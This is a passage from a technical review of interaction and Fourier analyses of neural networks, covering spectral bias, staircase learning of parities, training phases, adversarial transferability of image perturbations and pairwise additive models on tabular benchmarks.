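These are upper limits on the weight from about degree 15 upwards. If they are shares of the total, at most 2% of the weight is at those degrees. Two problems weaken this as evidence for low-order interactions. First, the total includes the constant term, which R² leaves out. A function equal to 10 plus the parity of 20 units has only 1% of its weight at degree 20, but all of its variation is there. Second, the theory uses random noise on real-valued inputs, where degree counts powers as well as interactions. For example, the cube of a single input has degree 3.

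Haris and colleagues also measured how strongly each token influences the output. Only 5 to 10 of the 256 tokens had at least a tenth of the total influence each, and the first and last tokens had the most. At most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total, so the theorem they compare this result with, which allows up to 1,024 such tokens, is a weak benchmark. The concentration is still striking, because even five such tokens have at least half of the total influence.

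Rewarding noise stability during training made small transformers learn faster. On modular addition, training steps fell from about 4,500 to 3,300. On WikiText-2, the reward cut the steps needed to reach high accuracy by about 75%. Without it, the WikiText-2 model became less stable as it trained, so ordinary training doesn't always make a language model simpler in this sense.

In this literature, "low degree" can also mean a degree that is still fairly large. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, study networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses. They prove that changing up to about √n of the n inputs usually leaves a random network's answer unchanged. A standard theorem then implies that most of the Fourier weight is below a degree of about √n. For 400 inputs, that degree is around 20, ignoring constant factors, and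 a sum of interactions among up to 20 inputs would not be easy to understand.

### When low degree is the wrong bias

A preference for low degrees helps only if the target function has a low degree. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) tested this in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*. They made target functions of ten binary inputs, each with five equal-sized nonzero Fourier coefficients, one at every degree from 1 to 5. They then trained a five-layer network on 200 examples and calculated all 1,024 of its coefficients after each pass through the data.

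The network learned the low-degree coefficients first and failed to learn the high-degree ones. It also learned low-degree coefficients that the target didn't have. So although the target was extremely sparse, the network was not a sparse copy of it. This suggests that a sparse task is not enough to make a network sparse, at least when there are too few examples to determine the function.

Gorji and colleagues fixed both errors by adding a penalty on the total absolute size of the network's Fourier coefficients. Calculating this total exactly would require running the network 2^n times at every training step, so they put the coefficients into random groups and penalised the absolute value of each group's sum. SPEX uses the same kind of grouping to search for large coefficients. On four real datasets, networks trained with the penalty predicted better than standard networks. Gorji and colleagues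 conclude that keeping the largest coefficients matters more than keeping the degree low.

### Low degree is not the same as sparse

With 100 units, there are 4,950 pairs, so a function can have a degree of 2 and still need thousands of coefficients:

| Function of 100 units | Highest degree | Non-constant Fourier coefficients | Variance in the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all units | 100 | 1 | 100% |
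| Sum of all single-unit parities, equal weights | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Sum of all pairwise parities, equal weights | 2 | 4,950 | 2% |
| Sum of all pairwise parities, normally distributed weights | 2 | 4,950 | About 15% |

The last row shows what Yang and Salman's theory predicts for the degree-2 part of a random wide network. All pairs have the same variance, so none stands out more than chance would produce. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect low degree, but no reason to expect a few strong interactions among thousands of weak ones. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) likewise describes the natural bias of networks as "dense and low-frequency" and treats sparsity as an extra preference that the researcher has to impose.

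With only ten units, sparsity is hard to distinguish from low degree, because there are just 176 possible terms up to degree 3 and even a dense low-degree function has a fairly short list. Longer inputs are a better test. On film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.76 with about 100 coefficients, and the best additive method reached 0.62. If 62% of the variance came from 400 single-word coefficients drawn from one normal distribution, and the rest were spread over all the pairs, I roughly calculate that the 100 largest coefficients would reach an R² of only about 0.45. The trained classifier is therefore sparser than a dense low-degree function, and these theories of low-degree bias don't explain the difference.

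### From all inputs to one masked input

Most of these results describe a function over all possible inputs, but the interaction experiments describe it only on one real input and its masked copies. If the inputs are bits, each bit in a masked copy has either its real value or its baseline value, so a bit that already equals its baseline stays fixed.

Fixing an input can never raise the maximum degree, because it removes that input from every Fourier term. So if a network has no Fourier terms above degree 3, it has no interactions above order 3 on any masked input. But a network that is only mostly low-degree may still have strong high-order interactions on a particular input, because the masked copies of that input hardly affect an average over all inputs. An input with ten units has 1,024 masked copies, out of perhaps 2^400 possible inputs.

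The symmetry argument can also apply to the masks of inputs that are not bits, such as word embeddings and pixels. Masking either keeps a unit's vector or replaces it with a baseline vector. Suppose all these vectors have the same length, and the angle between a unit's vector and its baseline is the same for every unit. The similarity between two masked inputs then depends only on how many units are kept in both or replaced in both. As in Yang and Salman's theorem, all interactions of the same order then have the same variance in an infinitely wide, fully connected network with random weights.

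A zero baseline breaks this symmetry, because a masked unit has length zero and the whole input gets longer as units are unmasked. Attention layers need their own analysis. Training is a bigger gap, because it adjusts the weights to real inputs, and most masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Kang, Butler and colleagues cite these papers as support for sparse, low-degree value functions, which assumes that the results extend to all of these cases.

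Researchers could also measure the average degree under masking directly. They would draw a random mask, hide or restore one randomly chosen unit, and square half of the change in output. The average of these squares, multiplied by the number of units and divided by the variance of the outputs, is the average degree. Each comparison takes two runs, and the method doesn't assume that the interactions are sparse or low-order. For the long inputs on which SPEX leaves a quarter or more of the variance unexplained, this would help show whether the unexplained part has a high degree or consists of many small low-degree terms. Repeating the measurement on the same network with random weights would show how low the average degree was before training.

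## Which interactions are learned first, and which generalise?

In the theory of infinitely wide networks, the degree of a Fourier term determines how fast a network learns it. Ordinary networks also change their hidden units during training, so the speed depends on what else the network has learned, and learning one term can make another much easier to find.

### How one term leads to the next

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1:

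f = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ and g = z₁z₂z₃.

The network receives n inputs and has to find the three that matter. Any linear method, which fits weights to a fixed set of features, needs at least on the order of n³ examples to learn either function. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, can learn f, but not g, from a number of examples proportional to n.

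The difference comes from the gradients. Suppose a hidden unit's weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ all start close to zero. At first, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the coefficient of that input's own term in the target. Only z₁ has such a term, so w₁ grows. The gradient on w₂ then includes w₁ times the coefficient of z₁z₂, so w₂ grows too. Finally, the gradient on w₃ includes w₁w₂ times the coefficient of z₁z₂z₃, so w₃ grows. For g, the gradient on each weight depends on the product of the other two, which is tiny at the start, so all three weights barely move.

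Abbe and colleagues simulated this with a four-step staircase, 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. The network learned the terms in order of degree.

The general condition, the *merged-staircase property*, is that we can list the terms so that each one adds at most one new input. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ meets it despite the jump from degree 1 to degree 4, because all four inputs have already appeared. But z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ doesn't, because z₂ and z₃ first appear together. The condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from about n examples. One exception is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, whose symmetry leads the network to give z₁z₃ and z₂z₃ the same coefficient, although only z₁z₃ is in the target. Almost any change to the coefficients removes this problem.

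A function's *leap* is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that training time grows roughly as n^max(leap, 2) for functions that depend on only a few of the n inputs. With 100 inputs, that is about 10⁴ for f and 10⁶ for g, ignoring constants. They prove a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, under extra assumptions about how SGD runs.

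These results suggest that AND effects are easier to learn than parities. An AND written as a sum of parities has a term for each input alone, so the larger terms contain no new inputs. The same is true of OR. This may help explain why the Berkeley group found that large Fourier coefficients were usually nested. But the coefficients of an AND of k inputs are only 1/2^k in size, so with ten inputs each step of the staircase is tiny. The theory also assumes that the inputs are independent, which words and pixels are not.

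### Learning a parity without visible progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied learning without a staircase. Their networks had to learn the parity of k bits out of n without being told which bits mattered. Guessing all but one of those bits correctly gives a prediction no more correlated with the answer than a random guess. For three bits out of 50, about 20 examples are enough in principle to identify the right set, but the number of steps gradient descent needs grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

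Standard two-layer networks, simplified transformers and even single neurons with oscillating activation functions still learned parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of settings, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of runs. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

Random search probably didn't produce these curves, because some runs would then have succeeded early by luck, and none did in a million trials. Runs that started from the same weights also took a similar time to succeed, even when they trained on different examples.

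Barak and colleagues explain the hidden progress with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. The gradient on each weight is the correlation between a majority vote of the bits and a parity, which is the target multiplied by that weight's input bit. If the target is a parity of k bits, multiplying by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the weights of the relevant bits receive larger gradients.

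When the target is the parity of two out of 21 bits, the gradients are 0.088 for the relevant bits and 0.0046 for the others. With a parity of four bits, they are 0.0046 and 0.0008, and distinguishing them from sampling noise takes tens of thousands of examples. The weights on the relevant bits can therefore grow larger than the others long before the error falls. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight rose steadily while the error stayed flat.

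These results cover only small parities, and the time needed to learn them grew faster than the original power law as n increased. Still, they show that learning a high-degree term late isn't necessarily overfitting. Most of the experiments used new examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise, and their accuracy on unseen data improved only when they learned the parity.

### Two phases of training

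The Shanghai group has tracked the order of interactions while training image, text and 3D-shape classifiers. For each order, it adds up the absolute sizes of the salient effects and divides by the average over all orders. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* describes two phases of training that are similar across AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN networks. Medium orders dominate before training. In the first phase, medium and high orders shrink towards zero while low orders grow. In the second phase, the network gradually learns higher orders. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen, so the group associates this phase with overfitting.

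Medium-order AND effects dominate before training partly because there are more of them. Ten units form 210 sets of six but only ten sets of one. Noise in AND effects also grows with their order. If the outputs were independent random numbers, the AND effects of order 6 would add up to about 120 times as much as those of order 1. An untrained network can therefore have mostly medium-order AND effects and still be biased towards low-degree Fourier terms.

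Some of the first phase could also come from the threshold, which is 3% of the average output change between fully masked and full inputs. Suppose the random initial effects stay at 0.1 while training increases the average output change from 1 to 10. The threshold then rises from 0.03 to 0.3, so all the initial effects stop counting as salient without shrinking. Plotting the effects without normalising or thresholding them would show how much they shrink.

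### How the two phases are derived

The group derives the second phase by treating training as a regression. The regression tries to reproduce the *finished* network's outputs on all 2ⁿ masked inputs by adjusting the AND effects. The group assumes that noise in the network's weights disturbs the signal that switches each effect on, with variance 2^k σ² for an effect of order k, and that σ² falls during training. Averaging over this noise gives the objective

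mean squared error + Σ 2^|T| σ² w_T², summed over all sets T,

where w_T is the current effect of T. This is ridge regression, which penalises large effects, and here the penalty doubles with each extra unit.

If the finished network has only one effect, of order k, and the regression fits only that effect, it learns a share of 1/(1 + 4^k σ²):

| Order | Share learned when σ² = 0.01 | Share learned when σ² = 0.0001 |
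|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |

Half of the exponent comes from the assumed noise. The other half comes from the masks, because an AND effect of order k is active on only one masked input in 2^k.

The result that low orders are learned first therefore follows largely from the derivation's assumptions. In real training, the network usually sees intact inputs with labels, not every masked copy with the finished network's output. The group also fits σ² to the measured distribution of orders separately at each stage of training. The close match means that one falling number can describe most of the change in the second phase, but it doesn't explain why that number falls. For the first phase, the group says only that the random initial effects move towards the regression's solution for a large σ².

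The link with overfitting also rests mainly on timing. The staircase theory predicts that higher-degree terms will often appear later even if they are real features of the task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a network on new examples at every step. If its interactions still moved to higher orders while its test loss kept falling, the second phase would not be a sign of overfitting.

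### Do high-order interactions generalise less well?

Zhang and colleagues tested generalisation more directly with the two VGG-16 networks they trained on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet. They treated the second network's half of the data as a test set and counted an effect in the first network as generalisable if it also appeared in the second.

Sharing fell from over 70% at order 1 to about 33% at order 6, which suggests that high-order effects generalise less well. Sharing was higher for positive effects (42.7%) than for negative ones (31.6%). After eight of the 256 passes through the training data, most of the effect was in orders 1 and 2, and much of it was already generalisable.

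Noise that grows with order could produce the same decline. Suppose each output has a random error of 0.1% of the typical output change, and the salience threshold is 2% of that change. A single-unit effect would almost never cross the threshold by chance, but on average 2.6 of the 210 possible six-unit AND effects would. If each image also had one real six-unit effect of similar size that both networks had learned, the networks would share only about 28% of their salient six-unit effects. That is close to the measured figure, even though the real effects in this example generalise perfectly.

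The extraction procedure makes this less likely, because its 2% tolerance can absorb errors much larger than 0.1%. But the procedure is not fully repeatable, as the two runs on one BERT model showed. The threshold also matters, because an effect of 2.1% in one network and 1.9% in the other counts as not shared. If high-order effects tend to be weaker, this will happen to them more often. Some of the agreement on single units, the lowest-order effects, is expected by chance.

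The most useful control would be a third network, trained on the same half as the first but from different initial weights. If those two networks also shared only a third of the six-unit effect, the decline would come from random differences between training runs or from the measurement, rather than from the change of data. If they shared much more, high-order effects would depend more on the particular training images. Zhang and colleagues describe no such comparison, so their result fits either explanation.

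### The interaction bottleneck

In separate work, Deng and colleagues find that networks have trouble with interactions at intermediate context orders, rather than the highest ones. Context order is the number of other units present when the interaction between a pair of units is measured. The average interaction strength is high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the other units are present, and low in between. They call this U-shaped curve the *interaction bottleneck*.

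The 2022 conference version of their work covered convolutional image networks and networks for tabular data. The 2025 version adds vision transformers, language classifiers and 3D-shape networks, and finds the same pattern, which appears by the tenth pass through the training data and then changes little.

Their explanation is that the middle has too many possible contexts. For a given pair among ten units, there is one context with no other units and one with all eight, but there are 70 with exactly four. If the gradients from different contexts are unrelated and average to zero, they mostly cancel. Deng and colleagues derive a learning strength at context order m that is proportional to

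(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m),

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. With ten units, this falls to 6% of its initial value at m = 5 and rises to 11% at m = 8. With 100 units, it would fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the middle, practically zero. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a much smaller effective number of units, arguing that the network's features are highly redundant.

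The same cancellation affects the measurement. Deng and colleagues average a pair's interaction over all contexts of the same size, then take the absolute value. With ten units and completely random outputs, the average strength at m = 4 would be 1/√70, or about 12%, of the strength at either end. A U-shaped curve can therefore appear without any learning. Taking absolute values before averaging would show whether interactions are weaker in medium-sized contexts or merely less consistent.

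Even if the bottleneck is real, networks can have it without any high-order AND effects. Suppose a pair among ten units has an AND effect of 1, and each of the eight triples containing that pair has an AND effect of −0.25. With m other units present, the pair's average interaction is 1 − m/4, which is 1 with no other units, 0 with four and −1 with all eight. Its absolute value is therefore high at both ends and zero in the middle, although no AND effect involves more than three units.

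### Training networks to prefer certain orders

Deng and colleagues also changed the curve by adding terms to the training loss. To encourage a range of context orders, they trained the network to classify from the difference between its outputs with different numbers of units visible. To discourage a range, they pushed the class probabilities computed from this difference towards equality. The curves changed as intended, and some networks became strongest at middle orders. The bottleneck therefore comes from ordinary training, not from a limit on what the networks can represent.

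They then compared ordinary networks with networks that favoured low or high context orders. This table gives the difference between test and training loss:

| Network and dataset | Low-order | Ordinary | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.66 | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 |

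The low-order networks fitted the training data less closely, but their test loss was the lowest in all four comparisons. The high-order networks depended more on the overall layout of an image. Their accuracy fell much less when the researchers masked the edges than when they masked random patches, while the choice of mask made little difference to the low-order networks.

These penalties target context order, but they also affect the order of AND effects. The penalty for low-order networks takes the average output with 70% of the units visible, divides it by 0.7, and subtracts the result from the full output. The difference contains none of a single-unit effect, about 30% of a pair's effect and about 83% of a six-unit effect, so the penalty acts mostly on high orders. The penalty for high-order networks acts on outputs with half the units masked, which on average contain half of each single-unit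 effect but less than 2% of a six-unit effect.

This is better evidence than the timing of the two phases, because the researchers changed the interactions and then measured generalisation. But loss also depends on how confident a network is when it makes a mistake. In the experiments on tabular data, the networks reached similar final test accuracies, so the smaller loss gaps may partly reflect more cautious predictions rather than more correct ones.

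## Do adversarial perturbations act through high-order interactions?

Deng and colleagues also report that their low-order networks were more robust to *adversarial perturbations*, changes to an input that look harmless to people but make a network give the wrong answer. A perturbation designed for one network (the *source*) often *transfers* to a different network (the *target*), making it give the wrong answer too.

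Quanshi Zhang's group uses interactions to explain both adversarial vulnerability and transfer, but measures a different quantity for each. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains vulnerability by comparing the interactions between regions of an image before and after an attack. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) explains transfer by measuring the interactions between regions of the perturbation itself.

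| | Ren, Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Region of the image | Region of the perturbation |
| What replaces a masked unit | Average pixel values | The original pixels |
| Output | Log-probability of the correct class | Highest wrong-class score minus correct-class score |
| Contexts | Each context order separately | Average over all context orders |
| Conclusion | Attacks mainly change interactions at high context orders | Perturbations with weaker interactions transfer better |

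### An image before and after an attack

Ren, Zhang and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers and a network for 3D shapes. They let the attacks change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range and matched the attacks to have similar effects on the class scores.

In ResNet-18, the attack lowered the average interaction only slightly when less than half of the image was visible, but lowered it from 0.01 to −0.059 at a context order of 95% of the maximum. For the wrong class that it favoured, the attack raised interactions at high context orders.

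These averages keep their plus and minus signs, so they depend on surprisingly little. If ū(m) is the average output with m regions visible, the average interaction over all pairs at context order m is

ū(m+2) − 2ū(m+1) + ū(m).

This is how sharply the average output bends as regions return. It contains no information about which regions interact.

Suppose an image has ten regions and each visible region adds 1 to the score. One attack reduces each region's contribution to 0.2. The full image's score falls from 10 to 2, but the average interaction stays at 0 for every context order. Another attack also lowers the full image's score to 2, but has no effect if any region is masked. This attack changes the average interaction only at the highest context order, from 0 to −8.

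The ResNet-18 result looks more like the second attack, which rules out a perturbation that simply weakens every region. But the attack was optimised to fool the network on the complete image, and masking a region removes the perturbation there as well as the picture. We would therefore expect such an attack to lose much of its effect under masking. Repeating the measurement with perturbations optimised on partly masked images would show whether high context orders matter to attacks in general.

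Like the interaction bottleneck, the result doesn't require AND effects among many regions. If an attack on an image with many regions changes only three-region AND effects, the average interaction changes about 53% as much at half the maximum context order as at 95% of the maximum. If the attack changes only five-region effects, the figure is about 15%.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

*Adversarial training* makes a network more robust by training it on perturbed inputs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the ImageNet classifiers by expressing the output as a weighted sum of pairwise interactions. In this sum, an interaction at 95% of the maximum context order has about a twentieth of the weight of one with no other regions visible. Attacks on ordinary networks still acted mainly through high context orders, despite their low weights.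 In adversarially trained networks, low and middle orders accounted for more of the damage.

To explain the difference, they measured how consistently each pair of inputs interacts across contexts of the same size. Their measure, like the uncancelled ratio in the comparison of 16 language models, is low when positive and negative values cancel. It was higher in adversarially trained networks, especially for small contexts.

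Ren, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks learn local features that belong to particular categories. They argue that it is hard to turn a peacock into a bicycle if the network has already recognised parts of a peacock. But the ratio measures consistency across contexts within one image, and doesn't test whether two categories share a feature. A smoother network, whose output changes less erratically under masking, could also have a higher ratio.

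They tried removing high-order interactions directly by dropping random pixels from adversarial images and filling the gaps with the average of the surrounding pixels. Dropping 30% of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44–56% of the images on three ordinary networks. Masking a single square covering a quarter of the image restored it for only 7–11%.

Random dropping weakens high-order interactions more than low-order ones, but it also erases and smooths the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. The images were also easy to correct, because the attack stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show that weakening high-order interactions restored the correct answers.

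The low-order networks that Deng and colleagues trained are better evidence. But the training penalty also discourages large changes in output when part of the image disappears, so greater stability in general could explain why these networks are more robust.

### Interactions inside a perturbation

Wang and colleagues mask part of a perturbation by restoring the original pixels, which avoids the unnatural patches in other masking experiments. Their average interaction simplifies to a comparison of each part's effect when it is added last and when it is added first. For n parts, it is

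1/(n − 1) × average over parts i of [v(all) − v(all except i) − v(i alone) + v(none)].

Suppose one perturbation has ten parts that each raise the wrong class's score by 1 on the source network, and another has ten parts that raise it by 10 only when all are present. Both raise the score by 10 in total. If a target network ignores one part, the first perturbation still raises the score by 9, but the second has no effect. This is the intuition for why weak interactions should help perturbations transfer.

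Wang and colleagues prove, using an approximation, that a multi-step attack produces larger interactions than a single-step attack. A multi-step attack recalculates its direction at each step, so it moves further in directions where the loss curves upwards. Earlier work had found that multi-step perturbations overfit the source model and transfer less well to other models, so the group proposed that interactions and transfer are negatively correlated.

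In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) add an explanation based on how the source network scores the wrong classes. If its second choice for a cat is clearly "dog", the attack will push the image towards "dog", which may not help against a target network whose second choice is "horse". If several wrong classes have similar scores, the attack mostly weakens "cat", which should work on both networks. They prove, under further assumptions, that more balanced scores among the wrong classes also lead to smaller interactions.

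If this explanation is right, the balance of the scores causes both weak interactions and good transfer. The correlation alone would then give no reason to expect that reducing interactions in some other way would improve transfer.

### Does reducing interactions improve transfer?

Both papers report a strong negative correlation for perturbations transferred between ResNets and DenseNets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 50 ImageNet images and kept the overall size of the perturbations equal. Each point in their plots is an average over the images for one attack setting, so the correlation is across settings, not individual images.

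Wang and colleagues also report average interactions for three kinds of attack. The table lists these beside the average success rate on the six or seven target networks they tested for each source. One attack relies more on the source's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, and another averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Source | Ordinary multi-step attack | Skip-connection attack | Noise-averaging attack |
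|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422, 44% | −0.012, 74% | 0.097, 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926, 39% | 0.037, 72% | 0.270, 73% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909, 53% | 0.395, 77% | 0.242, 83% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784, 51% | 0.308, 79% | 0.137, 80% |

For each source, the ordinary attack has the largest interactions and transfers worst. The other two attacks mostly follow this pattern, but on ResNet-152 their interactions are very different and their transfer is almost equal. The pattern doesn't hold between sources. The ordinary attack on DenseNet-121 has more than twice the interaction of the one on ResNet-34, but it succeeds more often on the same seven targets.

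The most direct test was to penalise interactions while creating the perturbation. Wang and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and compared attacks with and without the penalty. For perturbations made on DenseNet-201 and tested on InceptionV4, the penalty raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0%. It also raised the rate by more than ten percentage points for most other pairs of networks. In one exception, the success rate on DenseNet-201 fell from 96.8% to 94.0% for an attack designed against three networks together.

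The penalty also made attacks more successful against three adversarially trained targets, though these remained much harder to fool. Attacks from ResNet-34 succeeded 5–11% of the time without the penalty and 15–30% with it.

These gains show that the penalty improves transfer, but it does more than discourage interactions. By the formula above, a perturbation can lower its average interaction by making each part more effective alone, or by working better when one part is missing. This may explain why perturbations optimised only to minimise interactions, not to cause a wrong answer, still transferred better than random noise.

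### Interactions are close to curvature

The loss near an image x is approximately

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where δ is the perturbation, g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives. Both papers show that the interaction between parts a and b is approximately δₐHₐᵦδᵦ. If we also count each part's interaction with itself, the interactions add up to δᵀHδ, the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. To this approximation, reducing interactions and finding a flatter region of the loss are almost the same thing.

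Experiments could separate the flatness explanation from the interaction explanation, because curvature within a grid cell affects flatness but not interactions between cells. Researchers could penalise curvature within cells in one experiment and between cells in another. If both penalties helped equally, flatness would be the better explanation.

It is therefore less surprising that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that twelve existing methods for improving transfer reduce interactions. One explicitly searches for flat regions, and another smooths the loss by averaging it over noisy inputs. Their proofs all ignore terms above second order, and most ignore the operations that limit the size of the perturbation. Two proofs cover only classifiers with two classes, and for some other methods the argument relies on a rough similarity to a method already covered.

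The proofs also assume that the perturbation doesn't significantly change which activations are on or off. If none change, a ReLU network's class scores are linear in its input, so interactions can arise only in the step from scores to loss. But Wang and colleagues measured interactions in the scores themselves. Those interactions must come from activations switching on or off, which the later proofs leave out, or from changes in which wrong class has the highest score.

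Another gap is that all twelve methods were already known to improve transfer. The property they share would be more convincing as a cause if unsuccessful methods were shown to lack it. The paper's overview also lists three successful methods that are not among the twelve, including one that randomly transforms the image before each step.

### Flatness, similar gradients and shared features

Work from 2025 has mostly focused on how flat the loss is. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes sharp peaks in the loss as overfitting to the source network, and adds that a flat region helps only if the loss there is also high. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that its method made the loss flatter and improved transfer for all five attacks tested. It warns that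 its flatness scores aren't normalised between attacks, because some attacks raise the loss more than others.

Transfer also depends on the target, so flatness on the source can't fully explain it. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), one flatness-seeking attack succeeded 89% of the time against a MobileNet but only 24% against a vision transformer. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) accounts for this in its theory, where flatness improves transfer if the difference between source and target is limited.

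One such difference is in their gradients. If the same small changes raise the loss of both networks, an attack on one should work on the other. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that, for every pair of networks tested, the target was less accurate after an attack when its gradients were more similar to the source's. But in many cases, as the source kept training, gradient similarity stayed high after transfer had started to decline, so something else must also matter, perhaps curvature.

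*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) combines the two factors, arguing that adversarial training makes a source network smoother but its gradients less similar to those of other networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that adversarially trained sources produce perturbations with weaker interactions, but this result covers only the benefit of smoothness. If the two-factor account is right, stronger adversarial training could keep weakening interactions while making transfer worse. Checking whether this happens would be a useful test of the account.

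Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite another explanation, by Ilyas and colleagues, that attributes adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the correct class but are easy to disturb. If two networks learn the same fragile pattern from similar data, a perturbation that disturbs it should fool both. Interactions could still describe how the parts of that perturbation combine, but the shared pattern would be the reason it transfers between networks.

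### From images to text

The group's attack experiments described here used image classifiers and a network for 3D shapes. Its language-model studies, including those by Ren, Gao and colleagues, measured interactions in ordinary passages, so they don't show how an attack changes those interactions.

The results may not carry over easily to text, because the curvature argument relies on tiny changes to pixels, whereas replacing a word is a large jump. Adding or removing words also makes it unclear which units to compare before and after the attack. Wang and colleagues' definition avoids both problems if each unit is one word replacement that can be undone. With ten replacements, researchers could calculate the interactions exactly and check whether attacks with weaker interactions transfer better between language models.

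## How close do additive and pairwise models come to deep networks on tabular data?

The studies discussed so far start with a trained network and try to describe it with a few interactions. Other studies build models limited to low-order terms and measure how much accuracy they lose. Most of these use tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a measurement.

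### A sum of curves and surfaces

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) learns one curve for each column and adds up their values. The pairwise version, known as GA²M, also adds surfaces that each depend on two columns. *BAM* (2026) writes it as

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

When y is a number, such as a price, g usually leaves it unchanged. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, g converts the probability of "yes" to log-odds.

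Suppose we want to predict how many bicycles people rent each hour. Demand peaks in the morning and evening rush hours on working days, but around midday at weekends. An additive model can move the whole daily curve up or down at weekends, but it can't change the curve's shape. A pairwise model can change the shape, because it can include a term that depends on both the time of day and whether it's a working day.

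A pairwise model has no AND interactions above order 2 on the scale of g, for any row and baseline, because each term includes at most two columns. This is a stronger restriction than limiting each input to its own short list of interactions, because the model must use the same curves and surfaces for every row.

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that the split between single-input curves and pairwise surfaces is not unique. For example, we can add any function of time of day to the time-of-day curve and subtract it from a surface that includes time of day without changing any prediction. The size of a pairwise term therefore means little without a rule for making the split.

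### How the models learn their terms

Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced GA²M in 2013, along with a method called FAST for choosing which pairs of inputs to include. In 2015, Caruana and others used these models to predict pneumonia risk and hospital readmission, where doctors must be able to check what a model has learned.

The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a widely used implementation. It works roughly like this:

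1. Fit a small decision tree to the current errors using only the first column, and add a small fraction of its output to that column's curve.
2. Do the same for every other column, then repeat the cycle. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) says that this can take ten thousand iterations, and that the small steps keep the order of the columns from mattering much.
3. Score every pair with FAST, which makes one cut in each column and measures how much the four resulting regions reduce the remaining error.
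4. Keep the best pairs and fit their surfaces in the same cyclic way.

Other models replace the trees with neural networks. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train a separate small network for each column and add up the outputs. They report that this is about as accurate as other leading GAMs. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, use trees that gradient descent can train, with or without pairwise terms. They report better results than other GAMs on large datasets, and a further gain from training on unlabelled rows first.

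### Ranks on 51 datasets

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent comparison. It tests 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Most models got one default configuration and 200 random ones, each limited to one hour per training split. The EBM sometimes ran past the limit, which helped it slightly.

The ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. A win here means a better score on a dataset, by any margin. The table shows results for models that combine several tuned configurations:

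| Model | Type | Elo | Average rank out of 44 entries | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Deep network | 1569 | 8.5 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 9.9 | 8.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | Tabular foundation model | 1414 | 14.9 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Pairwise additive model | 1292 | 20.6 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1201 | 25.0 | 14.9% |
| Linear | Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 35.6 | 30.6% |

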